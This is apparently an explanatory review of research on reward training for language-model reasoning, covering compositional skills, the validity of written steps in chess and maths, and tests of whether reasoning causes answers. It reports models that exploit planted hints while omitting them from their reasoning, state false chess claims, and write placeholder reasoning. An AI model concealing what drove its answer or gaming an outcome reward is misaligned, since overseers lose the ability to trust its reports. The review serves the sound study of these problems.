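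On problems as short as those in pretraining, reward improved pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the length of the problems used for reward training. On problems longer than those in pretraining, rewarding the model for solving problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue say that these training problems were at the model's *edge of competence*, meaning that it usually failed them on one attempt but could solve some of them within 128. Problems with 7 to 10 operations were too easy to teach it much that was new, and those with 17 to 20 were so hard that it almost never earned a reward.

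This helps explain why strategy improvement required harder problems in the finite-field experiment, while chains of three to five parts may have been too hard for a model that had never seen a chain. The edge also moves as the model improves. Once it can reliably solve problems with two functions, it may be able to learn to solve problems with three, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest retesting the model during training and choosing new problems accordingly.

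A model may need very little exposure to a setting in pretraining for reward training to extend its reasoning there. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models on problems in two settings, one of which had been rare in pretraining and had appeared only in very simple problems. Reward training failed to extend the models' reasoning to the rare setting when pretraining had included almost no examples of it, but succeeded when those examples made up at least 1% of pretraining, with gains of up to 60 percentage points in pass@128.

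Some training by imitation on problems the model can only partly solve can also help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue added a stage between pretraining and reward training, in which the model learned to predict the text of worked solutions to such problems. With the same total computation, this beat reward training alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The two-part chains may have played a similar role in the finite-field experiment by making longer chains solvable often enough for reward to help.

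### Practising the parts or the whole

In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, models trained with reward on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but mostly failed problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training had never rewarded the models for combining skills, and their own model also failed to combine functions after reward on single functions. The lack of such reward may explain the failures on combined problems, but it doesn't explain how a model could find a new strategy.

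He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice by training two copies of a model for the same number of steps. One copy earned rewards for single operations and the other for whole sequences. For example, a sequence might start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

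Training on whole sequences made the model better at sequences and generally kept or improved its accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations helped much less with sequences, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. The difference was greatest on a task that required working out several branches and then combining them. Every model was almost perfect at the single operations in this task, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those operations soon fell to nearly zero as the full task got longer.

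He and colleagues attribute part of the difference to errors that build up over a long sequence, so two models that score almost the same on single operations can differ greatly on whole sequences. Practice on whole sequences also exposes a model to the intermediate results it will have to work from, which may be quite different from the starting points in single-operation exercises.

Kong and colleagues found a similar advantage for whole problems in an extended version of Yuan and colleagues' string task. They started with a model trained to imitate solutions that used three functions and tested it on new combinations of four. Its accuracy was 4.8% before reward training, 14.8% after reward training on single operations, and 42.6% after reward training on combinations. They also left eight functions out of reward training, then added them back either separately or in combinations. Adding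 them separately helped little on longer problems, although the model had already seen these functions in the solutions it imitated.

Kong and colleagues recommend imitating combined solutions before reward training, whereas Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with the separate skills. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Kong and colleagues' string task tested new arrangements of functions the model knew. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, both starting points did about equally well on new arrangements of familiar relations. Starting with separate skills worked clearly better on unseen relations, which the string task did not test. Both groups found that reward training should use combined problems.

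How the parts fit together also affects what a model learns. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied models that learned Countdown through reward. The models then solved problems with more numbers than they had practised, and used arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). This may be because a model writing such an expression from left to right has to choose the first operation before it has worked out the rest.

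### Measuring whether steps connect

We can predict a learner's accuracy on a combination from its accuracy on single steps. If a model gets each function right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should get both functions in a pair right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' model reached about 90% on single functions after practising only those, but less than 25% on pairs. Errors on single functions can't explain most of the failures on pairs, so the model knew the steps but usually couldn't connect them.

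The same calculation gives a rough measure of the model that practised pairs. If it was also 90% accurate on single functions, the predicted accuracies were 81%, 73% and 66% for two, three and four functions:

| Functions | Predicted from single steps | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 66% | 15% | 23% |

By this measure, the model could connect pairs of steps fairly well, but longer chains much less well. The last two rows probably underestimate its ability to connect steps. Some functions make a string much longer, so the later steps in a chain can be harder than the single steps the model practised. This would fit the finding that errors in single functions had become the most common failure. A fairer measure would test each function on the strings that occur in the middle of a chain.

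To use this measure well, an experimenter has to test combinations that were not in training, preferably including skills the model never practised combining. Otherwise the model may have memorised the combination as a single step, as the models that imitated combined biography questions seem to have done. The experimenter should also report how many steps the model had to connect, because a model that can connect two may not be able to connect four.

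In ordinary mathematics, nobody has a complete list of the atomic skills, so this calculation is much harder. As an indirect method, Kong and colleagues labelled the skills that two versions of a Qwen model used at each step in 643 problems. The version with more reward training used a wider variety of short sequences of two or three skills. This suggests it combined its skills more flexibly. But variety alone doesn't show that the combinations were correct, and the two versions may have differed in other parts of their training.

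## Whether the written steps are valid

Zhang, Neubig and Yue could require every step of a solution to be right because they invented the problems. An ordinary mathematics problem can have many sound solutions, and nobody has a list of them all, so a person or a program has to judge the steps. Whether training on answers alone makes written steps more correct depends partly on that judge and partly on the task. Reward seems to have improved the reasoning in some mathematics experiments and damaged it in chess.

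### How to judge a step

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks where possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a formal proof checker. These checks are dependable but narrow. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a survey of 200 students in which 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. A solution that adds 80 to 60 and concludes that 140 students like at least one would pass an arithmetic check, although it counts 40 students twice. A formal proof checker would reject this solution because it accepts a proof only if every line follows by fixed rules. But someone first has to translate the problem into the checker's language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated problem.

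In a game, a strong engine can check a player's claims about a position, but its evaluations are estimates that shift a little depending on how far ahead it searches. It also can't confirm that the player has a good reason for a claim, only that the claim is true.

Human graders can follow an argument in almost any form, but the educators who marked 16/64 disagreed widely, and some problems are too hard for graders. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four people look for flaws in a model's solutions, but had to drop four problems because they were too hard for the graders or the graders weren't sure they understood the solutions.

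Most large studies therefore use another language model as the grader, and these graders vary a lot in how well they match human judgment. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with human experts and found an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 reaches 1 only if the grader flags every flawed solution and no sound ones.) Samineni and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time, though it had the harder task of naming the type of error.

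Wen and colleagues ran their grader on each solution three times. If a grader wrongly accepted a flawed solution 20% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept the same flawed solution all three times only 0.8% of the time. But a model that misses an error once will probably miss it again, so repeating the check helps less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

### Chess analysis that a program can check

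Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, used chess so that they could check written steps without relying on a language model's opinion. A model that explains its move makes many small claims, such as that the move captures a pawn or gives check, that a certain continuation is likely, or that the player now has an 87% chance of winning. The rules of chess settle the first two claims, and the chess engine Stockfish can estimate the others. A standard formula converts the engine's evaluation into a percentage chance of winning, or *win rate*, so being one pawn ahead means about 59%.

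Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned language models to imitate 10,000 analyses that a program had assembled from Stockfish's data. Each analysis went through three candidate moves in a fixed format, gave a win rate for each, and recommended the move with the highest. The fixed format made it easy for a program to find the claims. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, in which one move is much better than the rest. The reward depended on using the right format and on the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a small separate network, but not on whether the analysis was true.

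The table shows results on new positions, which had 27 legal moves on average. The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated win rate and the engine's, in percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model recommended the move it had given the highest win rate.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
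| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for the move and the claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 16.4% | 36.3 | 96.4% |
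| Qwen3-4B | Then reward for the move | 54.6% | 100 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Then reward for the move and the claims | 54.4% | 23.8 | 96.8% |

Rewarding only the move made all three models much better at finding it but much worse at explaining it. In the Llama model, the win-rate error rose by 112% and consistency fell by more than two thirds (up to 69%, according to Kim and colleagues).

Qwen3-4B's errors of around 100 points come from a scoring rule that counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. The model must have almost entirely stopped giving win rates, and without them it couldn't have a highest-rated move to recommend. Kim and colleagues report that models trained this way often left the win rates out, or gave nearly the same one for every move. So the increases in error combine two different failures, and leaving out a win rate is not the same as stating a false one.

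The models also wrote false statements. Some wrote of a "forced mate in 10" with a win rate above 99.99% when no such mate existed. The Llama model's accuracy in describing captures fell from 46.3% to 12.0%. But Qwen3-8B improved at recognising which moves gave check, from 65.1% to 93.6%. Models trained without the imitation stage relied on superficial cues, such as the # that marks checkmate in chess notation, which identifies a winning move without any analysis of the board.

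### Rewarding the claims as well

To remedy this, Kim and colleagues propose *verifiable process supervision*, which adds a score for each claim to the reward for the move. A stated win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 points of the engine's and none if it is more than 10 points away. In between, the credit falls in a straight line, so an error of 4 points earns about 0.61. A missing claim earns zero, so the model gains nothing by leaving out difficult claims. Another score rewards the model for recommending the move it rated highest.

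The weights of these scores change during training so that the claims the model is worst at count for more. The model soon found it easy to recognise checks, and the weight for that score fell from one seventh to 0.05 within 20 training steps. Predicting the engine's continuation stayed difficult, so its weight reached 0.24 by the end of training.

The models trained this way found the best move about as often as those rewarded only for the move, and their claims were more accurate than before any reward training. This shows the damage was avoidable, though the improvement in the claims was to be expected, since the reward used nearly the same measures as the test. Three language models also judged the analyses. They gave Qwen3-8B 3.42 out of 5 after verifiable process supervision, and 2.58 to an equally accurate version that skipped the imitation stage and was rewarded only for the move.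 But the judges had instructions to value specific win rates when scoring clarity, and only the version with process supervision had learned to write those in a fixed format.

Kim and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini to reward good analysis. The resulting model often wrote as if it were thinking aloud, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini rewarded a self-questioning style as if it were careful reasoning.

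They found a similar pattern in school mathematics, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the final answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning less often, in 62.1% of cases, down from 82.1%. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the arithmetic in the steps also got worse, but in this experiment the share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. It fell from 66.9% to 61.8% when they started from the base version of the same model. When they also rewarded correct calculations and consistency, Qwen3-0.6B reached an accuracy of 76.3%, with 90.5% of its calculations correct and 88.9% of its answers consistent with its reasoning.

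The imitation training before the reward stage may matter as much as the reward. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained some chess models to name the best move directly and others to write out sequences of several moves. After reward training, the two groups played about equally well, but the first group's reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose, while the second group's reasoning matched its move.

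In a third chess study, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning instead reduced a model's false claims of checkmate from 28 to 0, although the share of best moves stayed at 9–10% in every version tested. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a chess model's claims less truthful, and those claims can improve even when the model's play doesn't.

### The argument that valid reasoning wins

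Wen and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about mathematics. Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of k attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. It can differ greatly from ordinary pass@k. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only 2 of those have sound reasoning. If we pick ten attempts at random, the chance that at least one has the right answer is about 67%, but the chance that at least one has both the right answer and sound reasoning is only about 19%.

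They used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on reward. The base model caught up on the AIME under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 contests, for up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is better evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's lead was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

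Wen and colleagues explain this with the earlier theorem, which holds only if correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They call this condition *logical coherence* and acknowledge that it can fail, because a base model may have biases that happen to give the right answer, and training could then reinforce them.

The condition probably failed in Kim and colleagues' chess experiment. After the imitation stage, Qwen3-8B recommended its own highest-rated move in 96% of positions but found the best move in only 21%. Its win rates were wrong by 31 points on average, so a model that followed them would usually choose badly. Attempts that chose a move some other way may have earned more reward. If, to use invented numbers, consistent attempts found the best move 20% of the time and inconsistent ones 30%, consistency in the two-method model with η = 1 would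 fall from 96% to 31% in about 40 updates. Kim and colleagues trained for 300 steps.

Rewarding the move also did little to encourage consistency later. Qwen3-4B found the best move about as often with a consistency of zero (54.6% of positions) as it did after verifiable process supervision had made it almost perfectly consistent (54.4%).

This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only when its condition holds. The theorem also concerns reasoning that is correct throughout, and these chess models probably almost never wrote a complete analysis with accurate win rates for every move. The condition is more plausible for a long calculation, where each step usually depends on the result of the one before. In chess, a network may recognise a good move from the position without using the analysis it writes, as the next section discusses.

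Even where the condition holds, reward stops improving the reasoning once the answers are always right. Wen and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-32B and graded its reasoning throughout. Among correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is expected, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group earns the reward.

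### Right answers without a derivation

One of Wen and colleagues' examples shows how strange the reasoning behind a right answer can be. The problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random, and asks for the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where there had been a red one. Qwen2.5-32B, before any reward training, counted the colourings that work for each number of blue corners:

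| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Of the 256 colourings, 115 work, so the model's answer of 115/256 was correct, but its working contained errors. Every colouring with three or fewer blue corners works. Each ordered pair of blue corners rules out at most one of the seven rotations, so three blue corners rule out at most six. The model's counts for two and three blue corners were too low by 8 and 16, and its count for four was too high by 24, so the errors cancelled. This could be a coincidence, but the model may also have adjusted its working to reach a total it had seen before.

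Mang and colleagues studied such cases in a small Qwen3 model that they had trained with reward for the answer alone. They sorted the flaws behind its correct answers into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, as when striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In 21 cases the model wrote a correct result that no earlier step supported, which Mang and colleagues call a *miracle step*.

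For example, one problem asked for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation. The model tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right answer, without explaining how it found this pair. It checked the equation only for n = 1 and declared the pair a solution.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. On the AIME, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. They think the model had memorised many of the answers in pretraining, although they accept that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, an outcome reward will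 reinforce this kind of recall as readily as a proper solution.

Larger models made such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had only answered correctly through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were chosen this way, these rates don't measure how often the models reasoned badly in general.

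*FAPO* (2025), which used a language model as grader, found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of various models' attempts that reached the correct answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for one set of olympiad-level problems. *FAPO* also suggests that flawed solutions can help a model improve quickly before it can solve the problems properly. They become less common as training goes on, but don't disappear.

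On some problems, the reasoning may not improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) followed problems that models failed to learn even though some attempts reached the right answer. The reasoning behind those right answers stayed poor throughout training.

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution, based on a list of criteria written for each problem. In their tests, this reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless slips also rose, from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed. Gemini-2.5-Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which could have favoured the new method, but a comparison with human judgments showed no sign of this.

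### Local coherence and global validity

A solution can be free of obvious errors and still fail to justify its answer. Suppose a problem asks how many butterflies are left after a third of 9 fly away. A solution that divides 9 by 3 and answers 3 makes no calculation error, but it gives the number that flew away. Samineni and colleagues call reasoning *coherent* if its individual steps contain no detectable errors. *Validity* is stricter, because it requires the whole argument to be logically sound.

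Other researchers use the words differently. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* calls a step incoherent if it comes too abruptly after the one before, so a solution that skips a line can be valid but incoherent.

Samineni and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on GSM8K, rewarding it for correct answers, and used GPT-4o to check its steps for errors. For about 85% of the problems that only the trained model solved, GPT-4o found no errors in at least one correct solution. The base model scored 0% on these problems by definition, because the measure only counts solutions with correct answers and it had none. Problems that both models solved allow a fairer comparison, and on these the trained model scored up to 96%, higher than the base model.

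This weakly supports Wen and colleagues' view that rewarding answers can improve the steps, at least in mathematics. The support is weak because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human labels. Samineni and colleagues themselves warn against treating the improvement as evidence of valid proofs.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical olympiads are a stricter test because contestants must prove their answers and graders mark the whole argument. In spring 2025, experts graded leading language models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the models earned very few marks. At the time, this was good evidence that models could be trained to find answers without learning to justify them.

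Scores improved within months. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. According to the companies, the olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs.

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned full marks in a top maths contest, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) quotes Xiaohongshu as saying it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das reported full marks for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), only the two Chinese systems went through the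 official process, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the other four.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes another unofficial test on the same problems, with a stricter rule. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any step it depended on lacked a proof. A model other than the one that wrote the proof checked it, and three former medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models did not solve the third problem in any of their 18 runs.

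Grading the proofs is difficult even for specialists. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind the MathArena website graded models on the 2026 USAMO. The team's first marking schemes were inadequate for several problems, and it heavily revised most of them. A language model then rewrote the proofs in a standard form, a panel of models graded them, and the team reviewed every solution by hand. Many solutions to the two geometry problems were hard to check because they consisted of pages of algebra.

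The results of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that language models can write long valid proofs. They are much weaker evidence about what training on answers alone can teach, because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. A developer who wants to reward proofs therefore needs some way to judge the steps.

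## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write correct steps that it didn't use to reach its answer. It may have reached the answer first and then written steps to justify it, like the pupil who copied 1/4 from a neighbour and wrote correct working above it. Even a careful reading of the steps won't reveal this. An experimenter has to change the steps or the question and see how the answer is affected.

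One test cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer at once. Another puts a mistake into a step to see whether the answer changes. A third leaves the reasoning alone and adds a hint to the question that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a reader can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues ran the first two tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

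### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned the cutting test into a score, the *causal importance* of reasoning. Suppose the model's reasoning is T tokens long. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to stop reasoning after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T. Then

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With H as the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before,

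JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

The divergence, in bits, is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% during the first half of its reasoning and 90% during the second half, the divergence is about 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the start, the score is 0.

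A low score is a little ambiguous. If the jump from 10% to 90% came a tenth of the way through, the score would be only 0.05, but the opening lines might still have produced the answer and the rest checked it.

*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to get the answer from it. Yu and colleagues delete every mention of the final answer from the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini to answer by following the rest, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the reasoning can leave out steps and still lead GPT-4o-mini to the same answer. A low score is more informative, since it means the text was too vague to follow without the question.

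### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, on each of 40 tasks, such as simplifying fractions, rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudokus. They rewarded only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores, so reward seldom created a link between reasoning and answer where there had been little or none.

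The most extreme example comes from a Llama model that learned futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the squares. The prompt showed the required format, with the placeholder "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model copied those three words as its reasoning and then gave its answer.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This threshold is not sharp, since both scores also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency, but not significantly with gains in causal importance.

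Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of the tasks without written reasoning, so they trained further copies to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct copies did about as well as the ones that wrote reasoning, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote reasoning were ahead by 18 points. The first result also makes it less likely that a few useful lines at the start had been producing the answers on the tasks with low scores. If they had, the copies trained to answer directly should have done worse.

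The earlier account of averaging predicts this pattern, because an outcome reward doesn't keep a step clear or even relevant if the step doesn't affect the chance of success. On hard mathematics problems, the model probably needs to write down intermediate results, and in that case reward favours attempts where it writes them properly.

### Worked examples first, or a reward for using the reasoning

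As a remedy, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on some worked solutions before reward training. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote the solutions as if for a student. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning, without the final answers. These are the approximate scores at the end of reward training:

| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
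|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without worked solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. Two worked solutions clearly improved it, and larger sets raised it to roughly 50–63%. This suggests that on these tasks the model could learn to write useful steps but rarely produced them by itself, so reward had few useful steps to reinforce.

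The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance or the sufficiency of each attempt to its reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so they also scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the improvement remained. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly do, since it doesn't show the model how to solve them.

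### When the test becomes the reward

In *CRoS* (October 2026), Xiao Yu, Chen and colleagues objected to rewarding a model when cutting its reasoning short makes it fail. (Qinan Yu led a different group, which studied the 40 tasks.) Cutting removes information as well as steps, so a model can raise its score by writing reasoning with little information in it, which makes its answers partly guesses that change easily.

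They trained Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Some copies received the ordinary reward for correct answers, and others also received a reward based on one of the tests:

| Reward | Average length of reasoning | Accuracy on the trained puzzles | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1,331 tokens | 2.0% | 37.0% |
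| Answer only | 1,890 tokens | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Answer and change of answer when cut short | 350 tokens | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| Answer and causal importance | 316 tokens | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Answer and CRoS | 1,762 tokens | 34.5% | 46.8% |

Both rewards based on cutting made the reasoning much shorter. Only 27–30% of responses from models trained this way explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% for the new method, CRoS. Accuracy barely fell on the puzzles used in training, which agrees with what Qinan Yu's group had reported. On new kinds of puzzle, however, these models did worse than the model before any reward training.

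A reward based on inserted mistakes had a different side effect. A model that notices and corrects the mistake keeps the same answer and loses the extra reward. Models trained this way corrected themselves less often, in 12% of responses instead of 18%, and tried fewer calculations.

CRoS shuffles the lines of the reasoning without changing their content. It measures how much less probable the answer is after two shuffled versions than after the original, and gives more reward for a larger drop. Only correct attempts can receive this reward. On the new puzzles, CRoS also improved results on Wen and colleagues' stricter measure, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. The average score over different numbers of attempts was 43.4%, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary reward.

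However, CRoS calculates these probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. It therefore measures whether the order of the steps matters to that earlier model, and the model in training might use its own text differently. CRoS could also undervalue reasoning made up of independent steps, such as checking four cases that can come in any order. The results show that CRoS is a better training signal than cutting, but not that it measures the use of reasoning more accurately.

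### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

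According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that further training with rewards for correct answers made models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward encourages models to follow such hints but gives them no incentive to mention them.

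Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are public. The hints all pointed to wrong answers. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, and another that someone had broken into the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The rate was 79% for the answer-key hint but 36% for the hint about an earlier conversation.

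DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. The choice of judge does affect the rate. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 68.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases, while a combination of keyword search and three other models found one in 98.9%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single disclosure rate without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as an acknowledgment.

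Yu, Chen and colleagues used hints to test the models they had trained. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of cases before reward training, 18.8% after reward for the answer and 34.0% after CRoS. Under a stricter rule that required an explicit mention of where the hint came from, the figures were 12.1%, 13.3% and 26.0%. The rate was much higher after CRoS under both rules. Reward for the answer lowered the rate slightly under the first rule and raised it slightly under the second, so it may have no effect.

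One question asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin tosses. The correct answer is 0.234375, but a hint gave 0.24609375. The model rewarded for changing its answer after mistakes were inserted set up the right product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, then wrote the hinted number as the result. The CRoS model calculated 0.234375, wrote that the supplied information suggested another value, and gave the hinted number anyway.

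A model can disclose a bad influence on its answer and still follow it. The CRoS model followed hints more than the others did, scoring 0.218 on a measure of hint-following, compared with 0.139 after the ordinary reward. It was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. If the two hint measures cover the same questions, the share on which the model followed a hint without disclosing it rose from about 11% to 14%, even though the disclosure rate nearly doubled.

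Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning leaves out one cause of the answer, the hint. A model might mention the hint but pad the rest of its reasoning with irrelevant remarks, or omit the hint but rely on every step it wrote. The calculation in the coin example is partly used and partly false, and a single score can't show both.

### Mazes solved after irrelevant steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. Their models, which had about 380 million weights and no pretraining, learned to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a search in the style of A*, a standard route-finding method. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of steps so far and estimated distance to the goal. The written search,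 or *trace*, records each square A* adds to the list and each square it finishes with, so a program can replay the trace and find any illegal move.

The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on swapped ones, in which each maze came with the search from an unrelated maze, followed by the right path for the original maze. After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, a model given only paths solved 10.0% of new mazes, the model given correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one given swapped traces solved 83.3%.

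The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding correct paths. They did the same with models trained on a second type of maze, which looks more like a cave and can contain loops. The table shows how many mazes of its own type each model solved, and how often the trace was valid when it did:

| Type of maze | Traces in training | Solved, before and after reward | Valid traces, before and after reward |
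|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Reward never made the irrelevant traces valid. On the cave-like mazes, it made valid traces much rarer while the model got better at finding paths. Kim and colleagues' chess experiment showed the same pattern.

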